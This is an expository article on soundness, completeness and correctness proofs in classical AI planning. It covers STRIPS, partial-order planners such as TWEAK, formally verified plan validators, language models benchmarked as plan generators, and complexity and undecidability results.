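# Soundness and Completeness of Planning Systems, and What They Guarantee About an Agent's Behaviour

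## What does it mean for a planner to be sound and complete?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance which actions will achieve a goal. A planner is a program that takes a goal and a description of the initial situation and the available actions, and returns a plan, which in the simplest case is a sequence of actions. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, trace the field to about 1966 and the need to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Nau (2013), in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, lists Mars exploration, sheet-metal bending and the game of bridge among its successful applications.

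A planner is sound if every plan it returns solves the problem, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Researchers can prove either property once for all problems of a given kind, which is not possible for most AI programs. But both properties are relative to the description the planner receives. A proof of soundness shows that a plan solves the problem as described, not that the description fits the world or that the goal captures what somebody wanted.

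### From theorem proving to lists of changes

The framework grew out of work on logic at the Stanford Research Institute. In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, Green (1969) treated planning as theorem proving. In the formulas he gave to his program, QA3, every changeable fact includes the state in which it holds, so AT(object1, b, s1) means that object1 is at point b in state s1. An action is a function from states to states, and an axiom describes its effect. For example, if the object is at b in some state, it is at c in the state that results from pushing it from b to c.

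To get the object from b to d, the user asks QA3 to prove that there is a state in which the object is at d. The proof has to construct such a state, which it gives as the expression push(object1, c, d, push(object1, b, c, s1)). Read from the inside out, this expression is a plan to push the object from b to c and then from c to d. Green remarked that he was "not insisting on finding a particular sequence of actions". Any sequence that led to a state in the target class would do, and planning still has that feature.

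When a robot moves, most objects stay where they were, but a planner based on theorem proving needs axioms stating that moving the robot does not move the boxes. After each move, it may also have to prove again that a given box is still in its place. AI researchers call this the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, avoided it by specifying only the relations that an action affects and assuming that everything else stays the same. Their program, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, describes each action by a precondition, an add list and a delete list. It computes the next state by removing what the delete list covers from the current state and adding what is in the add list. It uses theorem proving only within a single state, to determine whether an action is applicable and whether the goal holds.

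Fikes and Nilsson's *STRIPS* (1971) appeared a year later, and the name now refers to the notation at least as often as to the program. Today's textbooks teach a simpler version than the original, which allowed formulas of first-order logic in a state. In the simpler version a deleted statement is false, whereas in 1970 deletion meant only that the statement might no longer be true.

### States and actions

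*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a hypothetical software robot told to bring disk utilization below 90%. We adapt this example to fix the notation. Suppose the disk holds two files, paper and cache, and neither has a backup.

A fluent is a statement about the world that can be true in one state and false in another. Four fluents will do here: present(paper), present(cache), backup(paper) and low-disk. (A fifth, backup(cache), would never change, because the agent has no action that backs up the cache.) A state is the set of fluents that are true in it. Under the closed-world assumption, any fluent missing from the set is false, so the initial state is simply

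s₀ = { present(paper), present(cache) }

and it follows that there is no backup of the paper and that disk use is not yet low. Each of the four fluents can be true or false independently of the others, which makes 2⁴ = 16 states on paper, though the agent cannot reach all of them.

An action has preconditions, which are the fluents that must be true before the agent can carry it out. Its add list contains the fluents it makes true, and its delete list contains those it makes false. The disk agent has three actions:

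| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete(paper) | present(paper) | low-disk | present(paper) |
| delete(cache) | present(cache) | low-disk | present(cache) |
| archive(paper) | present(paper) | backup(paper) | (empty) |

The first two rows are instances of one action schema, delete(f), with the name of a file in place of f. Schemas keep descriptions short. Aiello and Georgievski calculate that with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, a single schema for loading a container stands for 45 million separate actions. The action model is the whole description of what actions require and what they change.

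An action a is applicable in a state s if s contains all its preconditions. The transition rule then gives the next state:

s′ = (s − DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a)

Applying an action removes the fluents on its delete list from the current state, then adds those on its add list. Any fluent on neither list keeps its value, which is how the notation handles the frame problem.

Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Classical Planning* (2010) gives the rule in this form. Aiello and Georgievski add first and delete afterwards. The order matters only if a fluent is on both lists, which can happen by accident. In the textbook's example, a schema for flying a plane between airports allows a flight from JFK to JFK, which both adds and deletes the fact that the plane is at JFK. If deletion comes first, the plane is still at JFK afterwards, but if it comes last, the resulting state gives the plane no location.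 The clean fix is a precondition that the two airports differ. None of the disk actions has a fluent on both lists, so either order gives the same result.

### Goals and valid plans

The goal for the disk agent is { low-disk }. A goal in this framework has the same form as a precondition. It lists some fluents and the values they must have in the final state, and places no condition on the others. *Classical Planning* gives the example of a person whose goal is to be rich and famous; a state in which that person is rich, famous and miserable satisfies it.

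A goal can leave much of the state unspecified. It can require each fluent to be true, require it to be false, or omit it, so n fluents give 3ⁿ possible goals and 2ⁿ states. The disk example has four fluents, which give 81 possible goals and 16 states. Its goal specifies only low disk use, so 8 states satisfy it, one for each combination of whether the paper, the cache and the backup exist. The agent can reach six of these. It cannot reach the other two because no action produces low disk use while leaving both the paper and the cache in place.

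A sequence of actions is a valid plan if each action is applicable in the state where it is executed and the final state satisfies the goal. Formally, a plan a₁, …, aₙ is valid for a goal G if PRE(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every i and G ⊆ sₙ, where each sᵢ is computed from sᵢ₋₁ by the transition rule.

Take the sequence archive(paper), delete(paper). The first action needs present(paper), which s₀ contains. It deletes nothing and adds backup(paper), so

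s₁ = { present(paper), present(cache), backup(paper) }.

The second action also needs present(paper), and s₁ contains it. Removing present(paper) and adding low-disk gives

s₂ = { present(cache), backup(paper), low-disk }.

The goal fluent is in s₂, so the sequence is a valid plan. The fluent backup(paper) persists after the paper is deleted because the delete action does not list it.

Three actions make 3 sequences of one step and 9 of two steps. Seven of these 12 are valid plans:

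| Valid plan | Fluents true at the end |
|---|---|
| delete(paper) | present(cache), low-disk |
| delete(cache) | present(paper), low-disk |
| delete(paper), delete(cache) | low-disk |
| delete(cache), delete(paper) | low-disk |
| delete(cache), archive(paper) | present(paper), backup(paper), low-disk |
| archive(paper), delete(paper) | present(cache), backup(paper), low-disk |
| archive(paper), delete(cache) | present(paper), backup(paper), low-disk |

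The remaining five fail for different reasons. The agent can carry out archive(paper) once or twice in a row, but disk use stays high. Deleting the same file twice fails at the second step because the file is no longer there, and delete(paper) followed by archive(paper) fails for the same reason. In that last case, the goal already holds after the first step, but the sequence is still not a valid plan because the agent must be able to execute every step.

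The count stops at two steps only for convenience. The agent can archive the paper again even when a backup already exists, so there are infinitely many valid plans.

### Sound, complete, optimal

A planner is sound if it returns only valid plans, and complete if it returns a plan whenever a valid one exists. Fern's *Classical STRIPS Planning* defines an optimal planner as one that always returns the shortest possible solution. When the action model assigns costs to actions, "optimal" usually means the lowest total cost instead.

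Definitions of completeness differ slightly. Aiello and Georgievski require only that the algorithm find a solution if there is one, so it may run forever on a problem that has none. Fern requires an answer to every problem, either a sequence of actions or "no solution". Read literally, his wording would let a program reply "no solution" to everything, but he presumably means a correct answer. The difference affects what a user can infer when a planner has not answered, but it does not matter for the disk problem, which has solutions.

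Neither property implies the other. A program that never returns anything is sound, since it never returns an invalid plan, but it is incomplete because it never finds a valid one either. A program that returns a valid plan whenever one exists, and returns delete(cache) when none does, is complete but unsound.

Forward search, the simplest planning algorithm, shows how a program can have one property without the other. It starts from the initial state with an empty plan. If the goal holds in the current state, it returns the plan. Otherwise it picks an applicable action, adds it to the plan, computes the next state and repeats. Aiello and Georgievski describe the algorithm as both sound and complete. Soundness, at least, is easy to believe, because the algorithm adds only applicable actions and returns a plan only when the goal holds.

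Completeness depends on how the program chooses actions. The algorithm as written chooses "non-deterministically", which means that the search counts as successful if any series of choices would succeed. A real program has to try the choices in some order. Suppose it always takes the first applicable action on its list, and archive(paper) comes first. It archives the paper, finds that disk use is still high, and archives the paper again, forever. This program is sound because it never returns an invalid plan, but it is not complete because it misses a one-step solution. It can loop forever even though there are only 16 states, so it must also detect when it has returned to a state it has already seen, and go back to try another choice.

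With that repair, the program is sound and complete, but the order of its list still determines which plan it returns. It returns delete(paper) if that action is first in the list, and delete(cache) if that one is first. Other sound and complete planners could return any of the seven plans in the table, or a longer one. Requiring optimality leaves only the two plans of length one, and an optimal planner may return either.

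These definitions refer only to the lists, not to what the names in them stand for. Fern illustrates this with toy blocks: if someone replaced on(A,B) throughout a problem with "prop1", it would make no difference to the planner. Likewise, if we renamed the disk example's four fluents p1 to p4 and its three actions x, y and z, the same seven sequences would remain valid for the same reasons. The computation doesn't use the fact that "paper" names something a person may have written.

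### The classical assumptions

These definitions belong to classical planning, the basic form of the subject, which restricts the kind of world a planner has to deal with. Nau lists eight restrictive assumptions. On the disk they come to this:

- The system is finite. There are finitely many states and actions, here 16 and three.
- It is fully observable. The agent always knows the current state, including the fact that there is no backup.
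- Actions are deterministic, with exactly one outcome in any given state. A deletion never gets stuck halfway.
- The world is static: nothing changes except through the agent's own actions. No other program writes to the disk, and the user does not touch the files.
- The goal is one of attainment. It describes the state at the end and puts no condition on the states along the way.
- Plans are sequential, one action after another in a fixed order.
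- Actions have no duration. Copying a file to a backup takes no time in the model, however long the tape drive needs.
- Planning is off-line. The planner finishes before execution starts and learns nothing from it.

Weld and Etzioni give a slightly different but largely overlapping list of assumptions: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, the agent is the sole cause of change, and actions are indivisible, with completely predictable effects. Much later research relaxes one or more of these assumptions, for instance by allowing actions with several possible outcomes or initial states that the agent only partly knows.

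The fourth item, the static-world assumption, can be stated formally. Nau describes a general planning system as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set E of exogenous events (changes the agent did not cause), and a function γ that gives the next state after an action or an event. The static-world assumption is that E is empty. The function γ then depends only on states and actions, and planning becomes the search for a path through a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions. The disk's graph fits on a sheet of paper, but Nau counts 10²⁷⁷ states for a harbour with 5 locations, 3 robot vehicles, 100 containers and 3 pallets, so a planner works from the compact description and never writes out the full graph.

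Few real disks or harbours meet all eight conditions. Fern defends the simplification partly because classical planners tend to cope much better with large numbers of states, and partly because many environments, such as a robotic crate mover's, come close enough to the assumptions. In 1970, Nilsson and Fikes already distinguished an operator, which the planner applies to a description of the world, from its corresponding routine, which makes the robot move. The transition rule describes operators, and it holds for the routines' effects on an actual disk only to the extent that the action model and the assumptions above are right.

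## How is a plan shown to be correct?

Anyone can check a single plan by computing the states one after another. But a soundness claim covers every plan that a planner will ever return, including plans for problems nobody has posed yet, so it needs a proof, which is short for forward search.

### Forward search

Let π be the plan that forward search has built so far, and let s be the search's current state. We must show that, at every point in the search, the agent can carry out π from s₀ and that doing so leads to s.

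The proof is by induction on the length of π. If π is empty, then s is s₀ and the claim holds. Suppose the claim holds for a plan a₁, …, aₙ that leads to sₙ. The algorithm adds an action a only if PRE(a) ⊆ sₙ, and it computes the new current state by the transition rule. So the agent can carry out a₁, …, aₙ, a, and doing so leads to the new current state. If the search backtracks, it goes back to a shorter plan, for which the claim already holds. The algorithm returns π only if G ⊆ s, so every plan it returns meets both conditions for a valid plan.

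This argument holds however the algorithm picks the next action, whether at random or with a heuristic (an estimate of how far a state is from the goal). A bad heuristic can make the search slow, but it cannot make the search return an invalid plan. Designers can therefore change the heuristic without redoing the soundness proof.

### Plans without a fixed order

The proof above relies on a current state, which some planners don't have. A partial-order planner works on a set of steps that are only partly ordered and adds ordering constraints as needed.

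The motivation came from a three-block puzzle called the "Sussman anomaly". Block c is on block a, and block b is on the table. The goal is to have a on b and b on c, and the agent may move only one uncovered block at a time. A planner that tackles the two goals one after the other gets stuck either way. If it puts b on c first, it can't move a, which is at the bottom of the pile. If it clears a and puts it on b first, it can't move b. Sacerdoti's planner NOAH (1975) avoided choosing too early by leaving the order open, but Sacerdoti himself described its basic operations as ad hoc. In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1985), Chapman recounts that he tried to copy NOAH and, after four readings and three misconceived implementations, had "a planner that worked, but no idea why". He then simplified it until he could prove something about it. The result was TWEAK, best known from the 1987 journal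 version.

The number of possible orders makes the proof harder. Twenty steps with no ordering constraints between them can run in 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a fluent may be true at the end of some and false at the end of others. A planner cannot try them all, so it needs a test that works directly on the partly ordered plan.

Causal links provide one. A causal link records that one step supplies a fluent that another step needs. A third step threatens the link if it deletes that fluent and could fall between the two. To see this on the disk, let the goal be { low-disk, backup(paper) }, and suppose the planner has chosen delete(paper) for the first goal fluent and archive(paper) for the second, without ordering them. Both steps need present(paper), and the initial state supplies it to both:

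- start → present(paper) → archive(paper)
- start → present(paper) → delete(paper)

The step delete(paper) threatens the link to archive(paper), because it deletes present(paper) and might come before archive(paper). The planner can remove a threat by ordering the steps, using either demotion or promotion. Demotion puts the threatening step before the step that supplies the fluent, which is impossible here because the supplier is the start. Promotion puts the threatening step after the step that needs the fluent, so the planner adds the constraint that archive(paper) comes before delete(paper). The step archive(paper) deletes nothing, so it threatens no link, and the only remaining order is a valid plan.

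If every precondition and every goal fluent has a link that no step threatens, then every order that respects the constraints is a valid plan. The proof is again by induction, this time along any such order. Suppose the agent has carried out the first k steps. For each precondition of the next step, the supplier has already run and made the fluent true, and no step since then has deleted it, so the agent can carry out the next step. The goal fluents hold at the end for the same reason.

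TWEAK solves the block puzzle by using promotion twice. Putting a on b would cover b, which the agent still has to move, so TWEAK orders that step after putting b on c. Putting b on c would cover c, which the agent has to move to the table, so TWEAK orders that step after moving c. The resulting plan is to move c to the table, then b onto c, then a onto b.

### The truth criterion

Unthreatened links are enough for correctness, but some correct plans lack them. Kambhampati and Nau (1996), in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, give an example that they credit to Mark Drummond. In each of two chains of steps, one step deletes a fluent p and a later step restores it, and nothing fixes the order between the chains. For instance, two technicians might each switch a server off and later switch it on again. The four steps can be interleaved in six ways, and all of them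 end with the server on. Yet a link from either technician's "on" step to the end of the plan is threatened, because the other technician's "off" step could come between them.

Chapman's modal truth criterion covers such cases. "Modal" refers to the words *necessarily* (in every order that the constraints permit) and *possibly* (in at least one). Leaving out variables, the criterion is that p is necessarily true at a point s if and only if

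1. some step that necessarily comes before s makes p true, or the initial state contains p; and
2. for every step C that possibly comes before s and deletes p, there is a step W that necessarily falls between C and s and makes p true again.

Chapman calls the step in condition 1 the establisher, C a clobberer and W a white knight. In the server example, either "on" step can be the establisher, and the white knight for each "off" step is the "on" step in the same chain, so the server is necessarily on at the end. For a plan with twenty steps, the test checks 8,000 triples of steps instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

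TWEAK turns the criterion into a procedure. It picks a goal or precondition that is not yet necessarily true and makes one of the changes that would satisfy the criterion, such as adding a step or an ordering constraint. If a choice fails, it backtracks. Chapman proved that any plan TWEAK returns solves the problem and that TWEAK is complete.

Later planners came with their own explicit proofs. SNLP, by McAllester and Rosenblitt (1991), drops the white knight and resolves threats only by ordering steps. It cannot recognise the server plan as correct, but as Kambhampati and Nau explain, it will still find a solution, because it can put one technician's whole chain before the other's, which keeps the links safe. A planner needs to reach only one correct order, whereas judging partly ordered plans quickly and exactly requires something like the white knight. Researchers who tried to delete the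 white-knight clause from the criterion had confused these two tasks.

UCPOP, by Penberthy and Weld (1992), extended the approach to actions whose effects depend on the situation. Chapman had shown that computing what is necessarily true is intractable with such actions, and several people, including Chapman, concluded that partial-order planning would not scale to actions of this kind. UCPOP needs only polynomial time for each refinement of the plan, because it never computes necessary truth for arbitrary partly ordered plans.

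### An error in the published theory

After stating his criterion for necessary truth, Chapman wrote that the criterion for possible truth is "exactly analogous, with all the modalities switched". Kambhampati and Nau found that this claim is wrong.

The counterexample has two blocks, A and B, both on the table, and a plan with two unordered steps, one that puts A on B and one that moves A from B back to the table. Under the switched criterion, A can be on B at the end, because the step that puts A on B might come last. But then the agent would have to start by moving A off B, which is impossible because A starts on the table. The only order the agent can carry out ends with A on the table.

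Nau's *On the Nature of Modal Truth in Plans* traces the mistake to a step Chapman did not write out. Chapman proved the half about necessary truth and said the other half followed by "modal duality", the principle that "possibly p" means the same as "not necessarily not-p". Duality holds in classical modal logic, where p is either true or false in every possible world. An order of steps that the agent cannot carry out has no final state, so neither p nor not-p holds at the end of it, and duality fails.

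Showing that a plan works in some order is also harder than showing that it works in every order. To show that it works in every order, we can check each precondition separately. Separate checks are not enough to show that it works in some order, because each precondition may hold in some order without any single order satisfying them all. Kambhampati and Nau proved that deciding possible truth is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time test for it can exist unless P = NP. Chapman's switched test runs in polynomial time because it ignores the steps' preconditions when checking what could be true at the end.

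TWEAK is unaffected because it stops only when every goal and every precondition is necessarily true. This guarantees that the agent can carry out the steps in every order the plan allows, and under that condition duality holds. The problem does affect work that relied on the criterion for possible truth. Kambhampati had earlier written that reversing the modalities would give a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a plan could possibly work. He later found that the resulting conditions were necessary but not sufficient.

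Chapman's report was widely read and included its proofs in an appendix, yet Kambhampati and Nau's correction appeared eleven years after it. I don't think this reflects badly on Chapman, whose main theorem holds. But a paper proof can depend heavily on a step described only as "exactly analogous", and years can pass before anyone tests that step. Even a flawless proof of this kind covers only the algorithm on paper, and the program people run may contain its own errors.

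### Checking the output

Kambhampati and Nau mention a way to end the search that makes much of this theory unnecessary for soundness. The planner can pick one order of a partly ordered plan's actions at random, run through it, and return it if it works, instead of deciding whether the plan is correct in every order. This last check only computes each state from the one before, however the planner arrived at the plan.

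A plan validator is a separate program that performs that check. It takes a problem and a proposed plan, applies the transition rule step by step, and accepts the plan only if it is valid. The standard validator is VAL, which Howey and Long presented in 2003 for the International Planning Competition. It reads problems written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the field's common file format.

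Any plan generator becomes sound when a sound validator filters its output. Let g be any source of proposed plans, and let f return a plan from g only if the validator accepts it. The validator accepts only valid plans, so f is sound. This holds for any g, whether it is a buggy planner, a person guessing, or a neural network. The filter cannot supply a plan that g never proposes, so it does not make f complete. It also does not catch errors in the action model.

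For most problems, checking a plan takes far less computation than finding one, since a validator makes only one pass over the plan. There are exceptions in principle. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023) point out in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* that some planning problems have no short certificate of the answer unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle gives an idea of why. Its shortest solution with n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a validator has to go through all of them.

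The argument now depends entirely on the validator, which is also a program. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found faulty plans that VAL accepts as correct. They also found correct plans on which VAL crashes and on which INVAL, a slower validator written to follow the definition of PDDL more closely, never finishes. The crashes are inconvenient, but only the accepted faulty plans invalidate the argument about f.

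To address this, they wrote a validator and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for constructing computer-checked proofs. They define "plan" recursively. The empty plan leads from a state M to M′ if M = M′, and a plan that begins with action α leads from M to M′ if M satisfies the precondition of α and the rest of the plan leads from the state α produces to M′. The induction for forward search has the same structure. They then proved that a much faster implementation accepts exactly the plans that satisfy the definition. The resulting program is competitive with VAL in speed and much faster than INVAL.

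Isabelle checks this proof by passing every inference through a small kernel that implements the rules of logic. A bug in the rest of Isabelle can cause an error message, but it cannot produce a false theorem. The kernel would not accept a phrase like "exactly analogous" as a proof step. *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2020) includes the formal proofs, so readers can run the check themselves.

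People still have to read the definition of a valid plan and agree that it is right, because no proof can do that for them. A shorter definition makes this easier. Abdulaziz and Lammich's definition takes 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL and 163 for INVAL, though they call these figures indicative because the three programs support different features. They also proved some consequences that should follow from a correct definition, for example that a well-typed plan never leads to a malformed state. Abdulaziz and Koller, in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, have since built a verified validator for plans in which actions take time.

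### A verified planner with an unverified part

A validator can confirm a plan, but it has nothing to check when a planner reports that no plan of a given length exists. Abdulaziz and Kurz's verified planner covers both answers. It translates the question "is there a plan of at most h steps?" into a formula of propositional logic that is satisfiable exactly if there is one. It then passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for an assignment of truth values that makes a formula true. The solver does the hard work, and nobody has to verify it:

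- If the solver returns an assignment, a verified decoder checks that the assignment satisfies the formula and turns it into a plan.
- If the solver reports that there is no such assignment, it has to supply a certificate, which a separate verified program checks.

In a preprint, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020) state the soundness theorem that any plan the decoder returns is valid. Both directions of the translation needed a machine-checked proof, which exposed details that a pen-and-paper proof would probably have skipped. One step holds only if no action has conditional effects, which Abdulaziz and Kurz say they understood only while developing the proof.

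They also used their planner as a reference to test Madagascar, a leading SAT-based planner, and found that it sometimes reports that a problem has no solution of a certain length when one exists. Validating Madagascar's plans could not have revealed this error, because Madagascar returns no plan in these cases.

Their translation is an order of magnitude slower than Madagascar's. It also takes a simplified format as input, so anyone who starts with a PDDL file has to trust the unverified program that converts it.

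### Language models as generators

A large language model generates text by predicting what comes next, which doesn't guarantee that the plans it writes are valid. Its plans are therefore well suited to checking with a filter, which for several years rejected nearly all of them. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that this has changed.

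One study tested language models on 360 tasks, 45 in each of eight domains (families of problems with the same actions) from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks were newly generated so that the models could not have seen them in training, and the largest block-stacking task had 477 blocks. For each task, a model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, and had one attempt without tools. A task counted as solved only if the validator VAL accepted the plan. Three classical planners served as baselines, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

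Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best baseline, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, the baseline used in earlier studies of language models, solved 204. Among the older models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name in the files with a random string. As with Fern's renamed blocks, this makes no difference to a classical planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped to 231, GPT-5 to 152, and GPT-4.1 to zero. The results by domain, with 45 tasks in each, were:

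| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

I would not read much into the lead of 11 tasks. Without Childsnack and Spanner, which involve a lot of repetition, the leading model would be behind, and Scorpion Maidu is ahead in four of the eight domains. Picking the best of the three classical planners for each domain would give 253 tasks, though that choice requires hindsight. The classical planners also ran on a single processor core, while the models need clusters of specialised hardware. Still, it seems well supported that a program with no guarantee of its own now proposes about as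 many valid plans as planners designed for the purpose. Several of these plans have more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 has 1,729.

The obfuscated results are harder to interpret because Gemini's reasoning traces show that it recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure. Memory of similar problems may have helped it in those domains. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks in them than with the original names, the same as the net loss in the four it recognised. Recall of familiar domains therefore cannot explain most of the result.

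Filtering plans through VAL matters most to the user on the 115 standard tasks where Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. Without it, some of those failures could have reached the user as plausible plans that do not work. The figure of 245 also depends on VAL, and Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL accepted faulty plans. I know of no reason to think this error affects these tasks, but running the verified validator over the same plans would be an easy way to check.

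*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) returns to proving properties of the planner, with a language model writing part of the proof. It aims for optimal plans, for which a validator is not enough because it can confirm that a plan works but not that no cheaper one exists. The planner uses A*, a form of forward search that returns a cheapest plan if its heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. For each domain, GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic h and a proof that h is zero in every goal state and that no action lowers h by more than the action costs. Any plan from a given state must therefore cost at least the value of h in that state, so h never overestimates. The kernel of Lean, a proof assistant comparable to Isabelle, checks the proof, and a separate program rejects submissions that add axioms or leave gaps.

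LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 tasks from thirteen domains, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 272. More than half of the difference comes from the Spanner domain, where LeanPlan solved 72 tasks and Scorpion 30. Pereira and colleagues ran the model only once per domain, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

One theorem in LeanPlan states that any plan the search returns can be carried out from the initial state and reaches a goal. This is the soundness claim for forward search, now machine-checked for the code that runs. As in the pen-and-paper proof, it does not depend on the heuristic. Even if the language model's proof were wrong, the planner would lose only its guarantee of optimality. Pereira and colleagues note that the proofs do not cover Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, the program that reads the PDDL files, or the definitions of what PDDL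 means.

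## What does completeness promise, and what does "no plan exists" mean?

A soundness proof covers only the plans that a planner returns. If the planner gives up, or is still running when the user stops waiting, what the user can conclude depends on the kind of completeness the planner has. Definitions differ on whether a complete planner must also halt when no plan exists. In classical planning, a planner can meet this stricter requirement, at least in theory.

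### Searching every state

Suppose forward search keeps a list of every state it has generated and ignores any action that leads to a state already on the list. With n fluents there are at most 2ⁿ states. The search expands each one (tries every applicable action in it) at most once, so it must halt.

Suppose the search halts without finding a goal state, and let C be the set of states on its list. C contains s₀ and no goal state. It also contains every state that an action can produce from a state in C, because the search tried all those actions. By induction, an agent that starts in s₀ stays in C whatever actions it takes, so it never reaches the goal. The search is therefore right to report that no plan exists, which means that no plan reaches the goal in the action model.

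Depth-first search, which follows one sequence of actions as far as it goes before trying another, can run forever without the list, as the disk program did when it kept archiving the paper. A depth limit also prevents this. If a plan passes through the same state twice, we can cut the actions between the two visits and still have a valid plan. A shortest plan therefore visits no state twice and has at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps. The disk has four fluents, so a search that abandons every sequence after 15 steps is complete.

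Some problems need all 2ⁿ − 1 steps. One example is a counter with n bits, where each bit is a fluent and actions can require a fluent to be false as well as true. Each bit has one action, which requires that bit to be false and all lower bits to be true. The action makes the bit true and the lower bits false, which adds one to the number. The agent starts with every bit false and has to make them all true. Until then, only one action is applicable in each state, so the agent must go through every number in order. With three bits it goes through 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111, which takes seven steps. With 60 bits the description still fits on a few pages, but a machine that carries out a billion steps per second would need more than 36 years to finish the plan.

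Finding out that a plan exists sometimes takes much less computation than producing the plan. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, give the Tower of Hanoi as an example. The length of its shortest plan is quick to compute, but writing the plan out takes exponential time.

### The cost of an answer

For most problems, nobody has such a shortcut. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them, though nobody has proved this.

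The first half of the proof shows that polynomial memory is enough. Bylander uses a search that keeps no list of visited states. To find out whether at most N steps lead from state S to state T, it goes through every possible state M and checks whether at most N/2 steps lead from S to M and at most N/2 from M to T. It splits each of these checks in the same way until N is 1, when it can get the answer directly from the actions. Starting from N = 2ⁿ takes n halvings, so the computer stores only about n midpoints at any time. For 20 fluents that is about 20 states, whereas a list of visited states can grow to over a million. But the search can make about 2⁴²⁰ calls to itself, so it is impractical for finding plans.

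The other half shows that planning is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of transitions. Bylander turns each transition at each tape square into an action. A machine that uses a polynomial amount of tape becomes a planning problem of polynomial size, and solving it amounts to running the machine.

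Restricting the actions helps less than one might hope:

| Restriction on actions | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete |
| At most two preconditions, both positive, and two effects | PSPACE-complete |
| At most one effect | PSPACE-complete |
| At most one precondition | PSPACE-complete |
| Effects only make fluents true | NP-complete |
| Positive preconditions and one effect | polynomial |
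| At most one precondition, and a fixed number of goal fluents | polynomial |
| No preconditions | polynomial |

If actions only make fluents true, no plan needs more steps than there are fluents. Every solvable instance therefore has a plan short enough to serve as a certificate, so deciding whether a plan exists is in NP. This is still hard because making one fluent true can block an action that requires it to be false. The disk problem belongs to one of the easy classes. Each of its actions has one precondition and its goal has one fluent, so a planner can work backwards one fluent at a time. To achieve low-disk, it needs present(paper) or present(cache), and the initial state contains both.

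Bylander's results don't settle whether deciding if a plan exists is NP-complete when every action has just one precondition and one effect, either of which may be negative, and the question is still open. The problem is known to be NP-hard. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) uses a SAT solver on small instances to investigate whether it is harder than NP-complete.

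Bylander points out that his results hold for every kind of planner, because they concern the planning problem itself. Unless P = PSPACE, every complete planner is therefore hopelessly slow on some problems. In the experiment by Pereira and colleagues, each planner had 300 seconds per task. Scorpion's search method finds a plan whenever one exists, but Scorpion left 898 of the 1,170 tasks unsolved. Its completeness doesn't help a user who has only 300 seconds, because the user still doesn't know whether those tasks have plans.

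### When there are infinitely many states

Bylander's table covers problems that list every action separately. With action schemas, a short description can define exponentially many fluents. Erol and colleagues show that deciding whether a plan exists can then require exponential memory, but the number of states is still finite, so an exhaustive search halts.

This changes if the language has function symbols, which can build new names from old ones without limit, such as copy(paper) and copy(copy(paper)). There are then infinitely many possible states. Erol and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such problem, whether a plan exists, even if actions delete nothing and have at most one precondition each.

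Whether a plan exists can be undecidable because a planning problem can imitate any computation. In Chapman's first undecidability theorem, the fluents record the contents of a Turing machine's tape, the position of its head and its internal state, and the goal is for the machine to have halted. A valid plan is then a trace of the machine's run, so a plan exists if and only if the machine halts. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

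Chapman called this theorem "weaker than it may appear". The initial state has to specify the order of the squares on the machine's endless tape, so it is infinite. He left open whether planning would be decidable from a finite initial state. Erol and colleagues settled the question for languages with infinitely many constants. Plan existence in these languages is undecidable if actions may delete fluents or require them to be false, and decidable if they may do neither.

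Chapman's second theorem assumes a finite initial state but allows actions whose effects are a function of the current state, such as adding one to a counter. Erol and colleagues show that the theorem is about function symbols, not conditional effects as some researchers thought, and that conditional effects do not change how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists. This fits with UCPOP, which handles conditional effects without computing necessary truth.

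Even when the question of whether a plan exists is undecidable, a program can be guaranteed to find a valid plan if there is one. It can go through all finite sequences of actions in an order that eventually reaches each of them, and check each one. If no valid plan exists, the program may run forever, and the user can never conclude from the wait alone that there is no plan. Logicians call such a question semidecidable.

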